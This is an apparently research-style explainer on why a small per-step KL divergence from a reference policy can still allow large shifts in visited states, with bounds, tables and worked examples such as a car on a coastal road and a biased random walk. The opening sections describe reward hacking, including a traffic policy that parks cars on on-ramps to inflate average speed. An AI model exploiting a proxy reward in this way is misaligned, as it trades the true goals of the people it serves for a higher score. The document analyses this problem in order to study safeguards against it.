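# Why small action-distribution divergence can hide large shifts in visited states

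## Two ways to measure how far a policy has moved

Reinforcement learning trains a system, called an agent, by trial and error. At each step the agent is in some state, takes an action, receives a numerical reward and moves to a new state. Its policy gives the probability of each available action in every state. For a car, the state might be position and speed, and the action a turn of the wheel. For a language model, the state is the text so far and the action is the next token, a word or part of a word. A trajectory is one run from start to finish. Researchers usually model this process as a Markov decision process, which assumes that the probability of each next state depends only on the current state and action.

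The goal of training is a policy with a high total reward, and most methods give less weight to distant rewards. A discount factor γ, between 0 and 1, multiplies a reward t steps ahead by γ to the power t. At γ = 0.99, a reward 100 steps away keeps about 37% of its value. The weights add up to 1/(1−γ), which is 100 here. This sum serves as the effective horizon, which is roughly the number of steps that matter. If episodes have a fixed length T and rewards aren't discounted, the effective horizon is T.

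### Proxy rewards and the reference policy

The reward a designer can write down or learn from data is seldom exactly what the designer wants. *Correlated Proxies* (Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan, 2024) gives the example of a traffic simulator in which a few autonomous cars drive among many human drivers. The designer wants a short total commute for everyone, which is the true reward, but training optimises average speed as a proxy. In ordinary traffic, higher average speeds go with shorter commutes. However, a policy trained hard on average speed parks the autonomous cars on the on-ramps. This raises the average by keeping the highway clear, but the drivers stuck on the ramps never finish their commutes.

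This is reward hacking, which Laidlaw and colleagues define relative to a reference policy, a trusted policy that exists before training starts (they call it the base policy). In the traffic case, the reference policy is a standard model of human driving; for a language model, it is usually the model before reinforcement learning. A reward function counts as a proxy if it correlates with the true reward over the states and actions that the reference policy produces. Hacking occurs when a policy optimised for the proxy earns less true reward than the reference policy. By this definition, a mediocre policy that still earns more true reward than the reference policy is not reward hacking.

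The definition also suggests a remedy. Human drivers hardly ever stop permanently on an on-ramp, so the reference policy almost never reaches the states where speed is a poor proxy for commute time. If training kept the new policy close to the reference, the proxy might remain reliable. Two obvious ways to measure closeness are to compare the actions the policies take and to compare the states they visit.

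### Comparing actions

The common measure of the first kind is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, or KL. Write π for the trained policy and π₀ for the reference. In a given state s,

KL(π ‖ π₀) = Σ π(a|s) · ln( π(a|s) / π₀(a|s) ),

where the sum runs over all actions a. The result is zero when the two policies agree exactly and positive otherwise. With natural logarithms the unit is the nat. This quantity, for one state, is the action-level KL.

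Suppose the reference policy picks left or right with equal probability and the trained policy picks left 55% of the time. The action-level KL is then 0.55 · ln(1.1) + 0.45 · ln(0.9) ≈ 0.005 nats, which is very small. KL is the average evidence that a single choice gives an observer about which policy made it, so at 0.005 nats per choice the observer needs roughly 600 choices to reach odds of 20 to 1.

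A second measure, total variation distance, is easier to interpret. It is the largest difference between the probabilities that two distributions assign to the same event. For a finite set of actions, it equals half the sum of the absolute differences in probability, so for 55/45 against 50/50 it is 0.05. It lies between 0 and 1, whereas KL has no upper limit and is infinite if the trained policy takes an action that has zero probability under the reference.

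### Comparing visited states

The state visitation distribution describes how often a policy visits each state. If a policy spends 30 of 100 steps in some state, that state has probability 0.3. With discounting, earlier visits count more. At γ = 0.9, the first step has a weight of 0.1 and the tenth about 0.039. *Trust Region Policy Optimization* (Schulman, Levine and colleagues, 2015) uses the discounted version without normalizing it to sum to 1.

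The state-action occupancy is a distribution over pairs of state and action, rather than over states alone. The probability of each pair is the probability of being in the state times the policy's probability of taking the action there. The action-level KL measures changes only in the second factor. The first factor depends on both the policy and the environment.

But a policy's occupancy determines its return. Laidlaw and colleagues define return as the discounted average of reward per step, and show that it equals the expected reward of a state-action pair drawn from the policy's occupancy. So if rewards run from 0 to 1 and two policies' occupancies are within a total variation distance of 0.05, their returns differ by at most 0.05. This holds for every reward function on that scale, including a true reward that no one has managed to write down. A distance of 0.05 between action distributions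 does not guarantee this, because any bound on the resulting shift in states loosens as the horizon grows.

### The usual penalty

In practice designers mostly penalise the difference in actions. The standard objective is

(average proxy reward) − β · (average action-level KL from the reference policy),

with a coefficient β that sets the price of departure. Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues (2019), in *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences*, used an early version for text. They took the score that a learned reward model gave to an output and subtracted β times the logarithm of a ratio: the output's probability under the trained model over its probability under the original one. Averaged over the trained model's outputs, that logarithm is the KL between the two models' distributions over whole outputs.

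They gave several reasons for the penalty. It keeps the policy in the range where the reward model is valid, it discourages collapse onto a few outputs, and in their style tasks it kept the text coherent and on topic. *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (2020) supports the first reason with an experiment that trained summarisers at a range of penalty strengths and asked people to judge the results. Light optimisation improved the summaries. Under heavier optimisation, people liked them less and less while the reward model's predictions stayed high, and eventually its scores were negatively correlated with human preference.

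The action-level KL is also easy to compute, because both policies output the probability of every action. They don't output their occupancies, so Laidlaw and colleagues had to train a separate network to estimate the divergence between the two occupancies.

When there is only one decision to make, the best policy under the KL penalty multiplies each response's reference probability by e^(reward/β) and rescales the results to sum to 1. At β = 0.1, a response that scores 0.2 higher than another has its relative odds multiplied by about 7.4, whether or not the higher score is deserved. *Verifier Errors in RLVR* (2026) notes that a KL penalty limits how much the policy changes but not the direction of the change.

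Choosing β also does not fix how far the policy moves. Ziegler and colleagues found that runs with the same β but different random seeds sometimes ended at quite different KL values. For some experiments, they therefore set a target KL and adjusted β by at most 2% per update to reach and hold it.

The penalty is still common but no longer universal. *Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning* (2026) notes that the algorithm behind the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1 includes it, but that some later work drops it as too conservative for long chains of reasoning. *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) calls the penalty the most common way to keep a learned proxy accurate, but adds that it limits how much the policy can learn.

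### What "small KL" leaves open

A report that a policy stayed within a small KL of its reference can mean several things. A trajectory has many steps, each with its own action-level KL, and someone has to combine them. Three invented trajectories show how much depends on the method:

| Trajectory | Average per step | Sum | Largest single step |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 steps, 0.005 nats at each | 0.005 | 0.5 | 0.005 |
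| 100 steps, 0.5 nats at one step and 0 at the rest | 0.005 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| 1,000 steps, 0.005 nats at each | 0.005 | 5 | 0.005 |

The per-step average does not distinguish these trajectories. The sum identifies the long one, and only the maximum identifies the one with a single large departure. When the steps come from the trained policy's own runs, the expected sum equals the KL between the two policies' distributions over whole trajectories, because the environment's probabilities are the same for both and cancel.

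All of these measures are in use. The theory of Schulman and colleagues calls for the maximum over all states, but constraining every state is impractical, so their algorithm constrains the average, which performed about as well in their experiments. *Policy Gradient in Partially Observable Environments* (2018) argues that such an average ignores episode length, although in a long episode a small change of policy can drastically change the distribution of trajectories. Work on language models usually uses the sum over tokens, as Shah, Obando-Ceron and colleagues do in *A Comedy of Estimators* (2025). The choice of measure greatly changes the figure. For example, one experiment by Ziegler and colleagues aimed at 8 nats for a 24-token continuation, which is a third of a nat per token.

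Two penalties that use the same token-level terms can train a policy differently. *EMA Policy Gradient* (2026) compares their gradients, the directions in which they push the policy. With the sequence-level penalty, the push on a token depends on the divergence at that token and all later ones. With the token-level penalty, it depends only on the divergence at that token, so the push on an early token is the same whether or not it leads to text where the two models disagree strongly.

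The order of the two policies inside the KL also matters. If the reference policy uses a door once in 1,000 times and the trained policy uses it half the time, the KL is 2.76 nats with the trained policy first and 0.69 with the reference first. Putting the trained policy first gives a large penalty for taking up actions that the reference hardly ever takes, and a comparatively small one for dropping actions it often takes. Language-model training normally uses this order. Shah and colleagues call it the reverse KL, while *Probe with Participation Trophies* (2026) calls the same expression the forward KL, so readers have to check the formula. Schulman and colleagues put the old policy first. The order hardly matters for small differences, such as the 55/45 case, where the two KLs are 0.00501 and 0.00503 nats. *On a few pitfalls in KL divergence gradient estimation for RL* (2025) suggests that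 it may begin to matter in long training runs, where the policy moves further.

Averaging over states also requires a distribution of states. Schulman and colleagues use the states that the old policy visits. Language-model training, and the objective as Laidlaw and colleagues write it, use the states that the trained policy visits. Suppose the door is at the start of a 100-step episode. Behind it is a side room where the two policies differ by 1 nat at every step, and everywhere else they agree. With the trained policy first in the KL, the average over the reference policy's states is 0.03 nats per step, because the reference policy is almost never in the side room. For the same two policies, the average over the trained policy's states is 0.52 nats per step.

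In the rest of this report the trained policy comes first and the average runs over its own states, unless the text says otherwise.

### The car on the coastal road

Laidlaw and colleagues argue that a small change in the action distribution at a single state can make bad states much more likely over a long horizon. In their simulated diabetes treatment example, a policy that tends to give slightly less insulin than the reference policy ends up with glucose levels far outside the healthy range. A simpler, hypothetical example is a car on a coastal road. One sharp turn hardly changes the car's action distribution over the whole drive, but it changes every state that follows.

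Suppose the drive consists of 1,000 steering decisions, and the reference policy makes the sharp turn at any one of them with a probability of one in a million. The trained policy always makes the turn at step 100, which takes the car off the road, and otherwise steers exactly as the reference would in the same state. The action-level KL is the logarithm of a million, or 13.8 nats, at step 100 and zero at the other 999 steps. The per-step average is therefore 0.014 nats, less than three times that of the harmless-looking 55/45 choice. The two policies visit the same states up to the turn and almost entirely different states afterwards, so the total variation distance between their visitation distributions is about 0.9.

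A sum of 13.8 nats would have looked more alarming than an average of 0.014, so averaging is part of the problem. But no way of combining action-level KLs accounts for what an action leads to. If the road had run through an open field, with room to steer back at once, the same turn would have added the same 13.8 nats and done no lasting harm.

When an episode has only one decision, the divergence between actions and the divergence between occupancies are equivalent, as Laidlaw and colleagues point out, because the environment sets the first state and nothing follows the action. With more decisions, the two can differ. The textbook *An Introduction to Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2018) says that methods that limit the KL divergence between successive policies also bound the change in state distributions. This is correct, but the bound loosens as the horizon grows, and a loose bound still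 allows a shift as large as the one caused by the turn on the coastal road.

How far can the visited states move while the action-level KL stays small, and which features of the environment determine this? Actions can also differ a lot while the visited states barely change. A driver who makes the usual small corrections in a different order may disagree with the reference policy at almost every step and never leave the lane. A penalty on action divergence would be large for this driver, even though the change doesn't affect where the car goes.

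## How small divergences add up along a trajectory

In any environment, the summed KL limits how far the distribution of states a policy visits can shift. The derivation starts with the probability of a single trajectory.

### The sum over a trajectory

Write s₀, a₀, s₁, a₁ and so on for the states and actions of one run. Under the trained policy π, the probability of the run is

p(s₀) · π(a₀|s₀) · p(s₁|s₀,a₀) · π(a₁|s₁) · p(s₂|s₁,a₁) · …

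The p terms depend only on the environment, so they are the same under the reference policy π₀. Dividing the trajectory's probability under π by its probability under π₀ cancels them and leaves one ratio π(a|s)/π₀(a|s) for each step.

The logarithm turns this product of ratios into a sum. Averaged over the trained policy's own runs, the term for step t becomes the action-level KL at that step, averaged over the states the trained policy is in by then. Call this average D_t. For a run of T steps,

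KL between the trajectory distributions = D₀ + D₁ + … + D_{T−1}.

The chain rule for KL lets a designer compute the divergence between two distributions over whole trajectories without any model of the environment.

A two-step example shows how the averaging works. The reference policy picks the left or right door with equal probability, while the trained policy picks the left door 60% of the time, giving a KL divergence of 0.020 nats. At the next step, the divergence is 0.1 nats behind the left door and zero behind the right. The KL between the trajectory distributions is therefore 0.020 + 0.6 × 0.1 = 0.080 nats. The second term is weighted by 0.6 because that is the trained policy's probability of being behind the left door. Using the reference policy's 0.5 would incorrectly give 0.070 nats. The error is small here, but in the earlier side-room example the same substitution gives about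 3 nats instead of 52.

### From trajectories to visited states

Someone who sees only the state at step t knows less than someone who sees the whole run up to that point, and knowing less can't make two policies easier to tell apart. This is the data-processing inequality, and it follows from the chain rule. The KL between the two distributions over runs up to step t splits into two parts: the KL between the distributions of the state at step t, and the average KL between the distributions of the path that led there, given that state. The part for the path can't be negative, so the part for the state is at most the total. Actions taken at step t or later have no effect on the state at step t, so

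KL between the distributions of the state at step t ≤ D₀ + D₁ + … + D_{t−1}.

The environment determines how much of this allowance becomes an actual shift. Suppose the policy that picks left 55% of the time, where the reference picks it 50% of the time, makes 100 choices. The per-step KL divergences sum to 0.5 nats. If the state is a running count of the left choices, the KL between the two distributions of the final count is also 0.5 nats, because once the count is known, the order of the choices gives no further evidence about which policy made them. If the state records only whether the count is odd or even, the same choices give a KL of practically zero, because the two policies' chances of ending on "even" agree to about 100 decimal places.

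The same reasoning covers the discounted state-action occupancy, which mixes all the steps and gives step t the weight (1−γ)γ^t. To draw from it, run the policy, stop at a random step chosen with those weights, and record the state and action. Both policies use the same stopping rule. The KL between the occupancies is therefore at most the average, over stopping steps, of the sum up to and including that step. The term D_i enters this average whenever the run stops at step i or later, which happens with probability γ^i. This gives

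KL between the occupancies ≤ D₀ + γD₁ + γ²D₂ + … = (discounted per-step average KL) / (1−γ).

For the state visitation distribution the limit is lower by a factor of γ, because the action at the stopping step no longer counts.

So at γ = 0.99, a per-step average of 0.005 nats allows an occupancy KL of up to 0.5 nats. The occupancy KL can be at most the per-step average times the effective horizon, which is 100 here. Laidlaw and colleagues prove that the inequality becomes an equality in deterministic environments where only one sequence of actions leads to each state, which is true of text generation.

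When all T steps have equal weight, the timing of the divergence also matters, because late actions can't change early states. If every step contributes the same amount, on average only half of the sum has accumulated before a given step, so the KL between the state visitation distributions is at most about half the summed KL.

### From nats to probabilities

A KL of 0.5 nats means little by itself. To turn it into a statement about probabilities, researchers mostly use one of two inequalities, both of which limit the total variation distance (TV) between two distributions:

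Pinsker: TV ≤ √(KL/2)

Bretagnolle–Huber: TV ≤ √(1 − e^(−KL))

*A short note on an inequality between KL and TV* (Canonne, 2022) gives short proofs of both. The proof of Pinsker's inequality starts with two distributions that have only two outcomes. If the first outcome has probability p under one and q under the other, the KL is at least 2(p − q)². For 55/45 against 50/50, this gives 0.005, almost exactly the true value. The proof extends this to distributions with more outcomes by recording only whether a given event happened. By the data-processing inequality, this can't raise the KL, so the two-outcome result limits the difference in that event's probability. The total variation distance is the largest such difference over all events, so the same limit applies to it.

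One proof of the Bretagnolle–Huber inequality starts with the overlap of the two distributions, which is the sum of the smaller of the two probabilities for each outcome and equals 1 − TV. The larger probabilities sum to 1 + TV. The product of these two sums is 1 − TV², which is at least e^(−KL) by the Cauchy–Schwarz and Jensen inequalities. Rearranging gives TV ≤ √(1 − e^(−KL)).

| KL in nats | Largest TV by Pinsker | Largest TV by Bretagnolle–Huber |
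|---|---|---|
| 0.005 | 0.05 | 0.07 |
| 0.05 | 0.16 | 0.22 |
| 0.5 | 0.50 | 0.63 |
| 1 | 0.71 | 0.80 |
| 2 | 1 | 0.93 |
| 3.9 | no limit | 0.99 |
| 8 | no limit | 0.9998 |

Pinsker's inequality gives a tighter bound on total variation distance than the Bretagnolle–Huber inequality when the KL divergence is below about 1.6 nats. From 2 nats upwards it is useless, because total variation distance can't exceed 1. The Bretagnolle–Huber bound always stays below 1, and for small KL it is looser than Pinsker's by a factor of at most √2. *On f-Divergences* (2018) lists as another advantage that it gives a simple formula for the largest distance at a given KL.

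The table also gives the minimum KL needed for a visible shift. For two distributions to be 0.99 apart, the KL between them must be at least 3.9 nats. Spread over 1,000 steps, that is 0.004 nats per step, less than the KL between a 55/45 choice and a 50/50 choice. Canonne also quotes a sharper inequality, due to Vajda, which raises the minimum to 4.3 nats but is harder to use.

These are minimums, and a given pair of policies may need far more. Canonne applies the inequalities to the number of tosses needed to tell a fair coin from a biased one. For a coin that lands heads 55% of the time and a test that is right 99% of the time, the Bretagnolle–Huber inequality gives a minimum of about 640 tosses. Pinsker's gives about 380, and never more than about 400 however reliable the test must be. The actual number is around 2,200. Telling a policy with a 55/45 bias from an unbiased one is the same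 problem, so an observer may need a couple of thousand steps to reach 99% reliability, although the inequalities rule it out only for the first several hundred.

A small KL divergence can make a rare event many times more likely while leaving it fairly unlikely. Suppose an event has a probability of one in a million under the reference policy. Raising that to one half requires a summed KL of at least 0.5 · ln(500,000) + 0.5 · ln(0.5) ≈ 6.2 nats, and making the event certain requires 13.8, the same as the turn on the coastal road. With a summed KL of 0.1 nats, Pinsker's inequality limits the probability to about 22%. The two-outcome KL gives a tighter limit of about 1.2%, which is still 12,000 times the original probability.

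The textbook *Machine Learning. The Science of Selection under Uncertainty* (2025) points out that this ceiling has no closed formula but can be computed numerically. *Sharp phase transitions in high-dimensional changepoint detection* (2024) shows that raising a probability from t to x requires a divergence of at least ½ · x · ln(x/t) nats, provided that x is at most one half and at least 7.4 times t. The required divergence grows roughly in proportion to x, but only logarithmically with the ratio x/t.

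### Where the horizon enters

Other results skip KL and start from the total variation distance between the two policies' action distributions. Achiam, Held and colleagues (2017), in *Constrained Policy Optimization*, proved one while designing a training method that keeps an agent within safety limits. If d and d₀ are the discounted state visitation distributions of the trained and the reference policy, then

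TV(d, d₀) ≤ γ/(1−γ) × (average TV between the action distributions),

where the average runs over the reference policy's states. They state it for the sum of absolute differences, which is twice the total variation distance, so their version has an extra factor of 2. Xu, Li and Yu (2020), in *Error Bounds of Imitating Policies and Environments*, prove the same inequality. Since it holds for any two policies, they can swap roles, and the average may run over the trained policy's states instead.

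The factor γ/(1−γ) comes from adding up the discounted effects of a one-step difference. If the trained policy chooses one action in each state the reference policy visits, the next-state distribution differs from the reference policy's by at most the average distance between their action distributions. The environment can make that difference smaller, if two actions have the same effect, but it can't make it larger. As the trained policy keeps acting, the difference carries forward with weight γ one step later, γ² two steps later, and so on. In the worst case, it doesn't shrink along the way. The weights add up to γ/(1−γ), which is 99 at γ = 0.99.

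The worst case is an environment where runs that leave the usual path never rejoin it. If they rejoin it after about five steps, the weights add up to about 5 instead of 99. Without discounting, γ/(1−γ) would be infinite, and whether any such bound exists also depends on whether the agent can get back. *ACPO* (2023) derives a bound on the difference between two policies' long-run state distributions, but it assumes that the environment is ergodic, which roughly means that a policy can always get back to any state. Without some such assumption, a single early choice between two rooms with locked exits could determine which room the agent stays in forever.

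For state-action pairs, Xu and colleagues get a factor of 1/(1−γ), which is 100 at γ = 0.99, compared with 99 for states alone. The additional 1 accounts for the change in the action itself.

These bounds and the KL sum can give very different answers. For the 55/45 policy, with the same bias in every state and γ = 0.99, the action distributions are 0.05 apart. The total variation bound is then 99 × 0.05, or nearly 5, which places no restriction on the visited states. The discounted KL sum is 0.5 nats, and Pinsker's inequality then limits the shift to 0.5. This limit grows with the square root of the horizon, whereas the total variation bound grows in proportion to the horizon. The KL sum gives a tighter limit here because random choices partly cancel. In 100 choices, the biased policy goes left 55 times on average and the reference 50, but chance alone moves each count by about 5 in either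 direction, so the outcomes overlap considerably.

When the two policies differ at a single point, the total variation bound can be better than the KL bound. Xu and colleagues give an example in which an agent chooses once between two states and then stays in the chosen state forever. An expert picks the rewarding state 90% of the time and an imitator picks it 85% of the time. Their action distributions are 0.05 apart at the first step, which has a weight of 1−γ in the average, so the average distance is 0.05(1−γ). Multiplying this by γ/(1−γ) gives 0.05γ, exactly the distance between the two state visitation distributions. The first-step KL, with the expert first, is 0.011 nats, and Pinsker's inequality converts this to a slightly looser limit of 0.074 on the 0.05 distance. The total variation bound also applies when the trained policy takes an action that the reference never takes, whereas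 the KL with the trained policy first is then infinite and sets no limit.

The algorithm of Achiam and colleagues limits KL(new policy ‖ old policy), averaged over the old policy's states because it already has data for those. This average doesn't add up to a KL between trajectory distributions, because the chain rule would require averaging over the new policy's states. Achiam and colleagues instead use Pinsker's inequality to bound the total variation and then apply their own bound, which leaves the whole horizon factor outside the square root.

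### From visited states to reward

The last step uses the earlier limit on how far returns can differ when occupancies are close. Laidlaw and colleagues prove in Proposition 3.2 that, for rewards between 0 and 1, two policies' returns differ by at most the sum of the absolute differences between their state-action occupancies.

Half of that sum, which is the total variation distance, is enough to bound the loss of return. The state-action pairs that the trained policy visits more often than the reference policy gain a total probability equal to the total variation distance, and the pairs it visits less often lose the same amount. The loss is largest when every pair that lost probability has reward 1 and every pair that gained it has reward 0. Laidlaw and colleagues also show that for any two policies, some reward function produces a gap in return at least this large. That function gives 1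 to each pair the reference policy visits more often than the trained one, and 0 to every other pair. The total variation distance between the occupancies is therefore exactly the largest loss of return that any reward function on this scale can produce, which is useful when nobody knows the true reward.

Let K be the discounted summed KL, that is, the discounted per-step average divided by 1−γ. Combining the results gives

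change in return ≤ √(K/2) and change in return ≤ √(1 − e^(−K)).

This guarantee about true reward uses only action probabilities, and it is demanding. Guaranteeing that the true return falls by no more than 0.05 requires K to be at most 0.005 nats, which at γ = 0.99 is an average of 0.00005 nats per step. At that average, a policy that chooses left or right with 50% probability each could raise one of them to at most 50.5%. The 8 nats that Ziegler and colleagues aimed for in 24 tokens of text would leave the return almost unconstrained.

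Laidlaw and colleagues note that, for an equivalent guarantee, a limit on action divergence has to be smaller than a limit on occupancy divergence by a factor of 1−γ, where γ is the discount factor. They argue that with realistic discount factors, this leaves the policy too little room to improve on the reference. A policy that exceeds the limit loses the guarantee, but it can still earn high reward even when its action divergences add up to a large sum along the trajectory.

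Results about total reward contain a second horizon factor. Xu and colleagues study behavioural cloning, which trains a policy to reproduce an expert's actions. If ε is the average action-level KL over the expert's states, with the expert first, and no reward is larger than R in size, they show that the imitator's total discounted reward falls short of the expert's by at most

2√2 · R · √ε / (1−γ)².

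One factor of 1/(1−γ) comes from the shift in states. The other comes only from summing rewards over the whole horizon, whereas Laidlaw and colleagues average them. Imitation methods that match the expert's state-action occupancy directly already minimise the state shift during training, so only the factor from summing remains. Xu and colleagues add that this doesn't make such methods better overall, since the result assumes that training succeeds in matching the occupancies. *On Value Discrepancy of Imitation Learning* (2019) finds the same quadratic growth for behavioural cloning and advises care with one-step objectives when horizons are long.

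Xu and colleagues say that their bound is tight up to a constant, and they offer the example of the two permanent states as evidence. The example supports a weaker claim. The gap in it is proportional to ε/(1−γ)², whereas the bound contains √ε, and ε becomes smaller as the horizon grows because the policies differ only at the first step. Adding up the KL along the trajectory before applying Pinsker's inequality gives a better limit, √2 · R · √ε / (1−γ)^1.5. With rewards of 1 and −1 in the two permanent states, the numbers are:

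| γ | Actual gap in total reward | Limit by Xu and colleagues | Limit from the summed KL |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.99 | 9.9 | 295 | 15 |
| 0.999 | 99.9 | 9,300 | 148 |

The bound from the summed KL is within a factor of 1.5 of the true value at both horizons. The other bound is about 30 times too high at γ = 0.99 and over 90 times too high at γ = 0.999.

Guarantees for reinforcement learning can be just as loose. Achiam and colleagues show that one policy update that stays within an average KL of δ can lower the total discounted reward by at most √(2δ) · γ · A / (1−γ)², where A is the largest size, over all states, of the new policy's average one-step advantage over the old one. With γ = 0.995, the value used in their experiments, and taking δ = 0.01 and A = 0.1, this bound is about 560, although the total can't exceed 200 if rewards are between 0 and 1. They acknowledge that the penalties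 needed to guarantee improvement become large when γ is close to 1 and might allow only small steps. Their practical algorithm uses a fixed limit on the KL instead, to allow larger steps.

The limit from the summed KL is loose, but it still rules some things out. For example, a policy can't have a summed KL from its reference of 0.02 nats over whole runs, as a developer might report, and also spend most of its time in states the reference seldom visits. At 0.02 nats, no event's probability changes by more than 0.1. A very rare event can't have become common, but it may have become many times more likely, which matters if a single occurrence does damage far outside the 0-to-1 scale.

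If the developer had reported an average of 0.02 nats per step, there would be no contradiction, because the sum over 1,000 steps could be 20 nats, enough for an almost complete change of visited states. Laidlaw and colleagues construct environments in which the average is arbitrarily small and the policy still loses nearly all of its return. They do this by lengthening the horizon as the average shrinks. In their construction, a loss of at least 0.9 always comes with a discounted sum of 20 nats or more.

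## A slight bias repeated at every step

A policy with a small per-step KL from the reference can still visit very different states if it favors the same direction at every step. Suppose a walker starts at 0 on an endless line of numbered positions. The reference policy steps right or left with equal probability, and the trained policy steps right with probability 0.55. As in the earlier 55/45 choice, the action-level KL is 0.005 nats. It is the same in every state, so even a limit on the maximum KL over states would apply to a value of only 0.005 nats.

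The trained walker gains 0.1 positions per step on average, so the gap between the two mean positions grows in proportion to the number of steps. Chance also scatters both walkers around their means, but this spread (the standard deviation) grows only with the square root of the number of steps. The gap therefore overtakes the spread, at about 100 steps:

| Steps | Gap between means | Spread | TV between final positions | Summed KL in nats |
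|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 10 | 10 | 0.38 | 0.5 |
| 1,000 | 100 | 32 | 0.89 | 5 |
| 4,000 | 400 | 63 | 0.998 | 20 |

After 1,000 steps, an observer who sees only the final position can correctly guess which policy produced it about 94% of the time. The state visitation distribution over the whole run shifts less, with a total variation distance of about 0.6, because both walkers start in the same place and need time to separate.

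For this walker, the summed KL, K, nearly determines the result. The gap is √(2K) standard deviations, and the total variation distance is close to the probability that a normal variable lands within √(K/2) standard deviations of its mean. Pinsker's inequality caps the total variation distance at √(K/2). When K is small, the distance is nearly 80% of that cap, so a steady bias comes close to the worst case without a specially built environment.

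### Walking to an edge

Suppose there is an edge 20 positions away on each side, and the walker stops at whichever edge it reaches first. Mathematicians call this gambler's ruin, after two players who bet until one has lost everything. The reference walker ends on the right half the time, while the trained walker ends there 98.2% of the time.

Evans, Peköz and Righter (2023), in *Increasing Gambler's Ruin duration and Brownian Motion exit times*, give a short argument for the formula. Take any path that ends at the right edge, and swap every right step for a left step and the reverse. The result is a path of the same length that ends at the left edge. The first path has exactly 20 more right steps than left steps, and the second has 20 more left steps, so the first is (0.55/0.45)²⁰ times as probable, or about 55 times. Every path to the right edge has such a partner, and the ratio is the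 same for all pairs. The odds of ending on the right are therefore 55 to 1. With edges k steps away and a probability p of stepping right,

probability of ending on the right = pᵏ / (pᵏ + (1−p)ᵏ).

Because the distance k is in the exponent, a small bias affects the outcome more when the edges are further out. *A random journey through the math of gambling* (2023) gives the example of a gambler who loses 51% of even-money bets. The chance of losing 3 dollars before winning 3 is 53%, but the chance of losing 10 before winning 10 is 60%. For a gambler who loses 60% of the bets, these chances are 77% and 98%.

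The trained walker ends at +20 with probability 0.982 and at −20 with probability 0.018, so its average final position is 19.3. It moves an average of 0.1 toward +20 per step, so it takes about 193 steps on average to reach an edge, compared with 400 for the reference. Each of those steps adds 0.005 nats of divergence, for an expected total of about 0.97 nats. Over an episode of 10,000 steps in which the two policies agree at the edges, the divergence averages less than 0.0001 nats per step.

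How does this compare with the minimum for a single event? Raising a probability from 0.5 to 0.982 requires a summed KL of at least

0.982 · ln(0.982/0.5) + 0.018 · ln(0.018/0.5) ≈ 0.60 nats.

The walker uses 0.36 nats more than this, and the extra comes from the length of the walk. Evans and colleagues show that the length is independent of which edge the walker reaches, so it gives an observer separate evidence about which policy produced the walk. A walk of 150 steps points to the trained policy, and a walk of 700 steps points to the reference.

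A policy that varies its bias with position can reach the same 98.2% with the smallest possible summed KL. It steps right with a probability of 0.524 at the start, 0.513 next to the right edge and 0.79 next to the left edge. Its walks average 400 steps, as long as the reference policy's, so its KL averages 0.0015 nats per step, less than a third of the 55/45 walker's. KL-penalised training favours this kind of policy. If the proxy reward is 1 for ending on the right and the penalty is 0.25 times the summed KL, the best policy varies its bias in this way and multiplies the reference odds of ending on the right by e⁴, or about 55.

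### Why small biases are cheap

If the walker steps right with probability 0.5 + b, it moves right by an average of 2b positions per step, while the action-level KL is approximately 2b². Halving the bias from 0.05 to 0.025 halves the drift but cuts the per-step KL to a quarter, from 0.005 to 0.00125 nats.

The KL is zero when the policies agree and can't be negative, so agreement is a minimum. The curve is flat there, so the KL grows only quadratically as the policies begin to differ. In the formula, the positive term for the action the policy takes more often nearly cancels the negative term for the other action. The displacement has a nonzero slope at the point where the policies agree, so it changes much faster than the KL when the bias is small.

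A policy with more time can thus move the mean by the same distance for less:

| Probability of right | Per-step KL | Steps for a gap of 100 | Summed KL | Spread | TV between final positions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.55 | 0.005 | 1,000 | 5 | 32 | 0.89 |
| 0.525 | 0.00125 | 2,000 | 2.5 | 45 | 0.74 |
| 0.51 | 0.0002 | 5,000 | 1 | 71 | 0.52 |
| 0.505 | 0.00005 | 10,000 | 0.5 | 100 | 0.38 |

A slower walk reaches the same gap of 100 with less summed KL, but it also gives chance more time to scatter the reference walker, so the gap stands out less. A gap of three standard deviations requires about 4.5 nats at any small bias. The mean, however, can move any distance with arbitrarily little summed KL. If the true reward depends on the mean, as it might with fuel used or distance from home, the scatter doesn't limit how much the reward changes. The earlier limit on the change in return doesn't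 rule this out, because it covers only rewards between 0 and 1.

The flat minimum also means that a KL penalty never fully suppresses a small bias. Suppose the proxy scores a step to the right 0.02 higher than a step to the left, perhaps because of a flaw in a learned reward model, and β is 0.1. The best policy multiplies the odds of stepping right by e^(0.02/0.1) ≈ 1.22, which gives the 55/45 walker. Doubling β reduces the probability of stepping right to 0.525, but no finite β brings it back to 0.5. In a long enough episode, even this smaller bias separates the walker from the unbiased one.

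A penalty on the square root of the KL would behave differently, since the square root is proportional to the bias. *Decoupled Continuous-Time Reinforcement Learning via Hamiltonian Flow* (2026) includes an algorithm with such a penalty, although the penalty is between successive policies in training rather than against a fixed reference. For the walker, the penalty per unit of drift would be the same for a slight lean as for a moderate one. A weak enough flaw in the proxy would then not move the policy at all, while a stronger one could move it a long way.

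### Nats per step and nats per second

The per-step KL of 0.005 nats also depends on what counts as a step. Suppose each step of the walk takes one second and we split it into two half-second steps. To keep the same spread, each new step must cover 1/√2 of the original distance, and to keep the same drift, the walker must step right with a probability of about 0.535. The path then has the same mean and spread at every full second, but the per-step KL is 0.0025 nats. With 100 steps per second, the probability is 0.505 and the per-step KL is 0.00005 nats. In all three cases, the KL summed over 1,000 seconds is 5 nats.

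Girsanov's theorem gives the limit of this process, in which time is continuous. Kim and Sreenath (2026), in *Trajectory-Regularized Stochastic Optimal Control via KL Divergence*, state it for a system whose state drifts at a rate f under the trained policy and f₀ under the reference, with random noise of size σ in both cases. In one dimension,

KL between the path distributions = ½ · E[ ∫ ((f − f₀)/σ)² dt ],

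where E is the average over the trained policy's runs and the integral covers the whole episode. For the walker, the drift difference is 0.1 per second and σ is 1, so 1,000 seconds give ½ · 0.01 · 1,000 = 5 nats.

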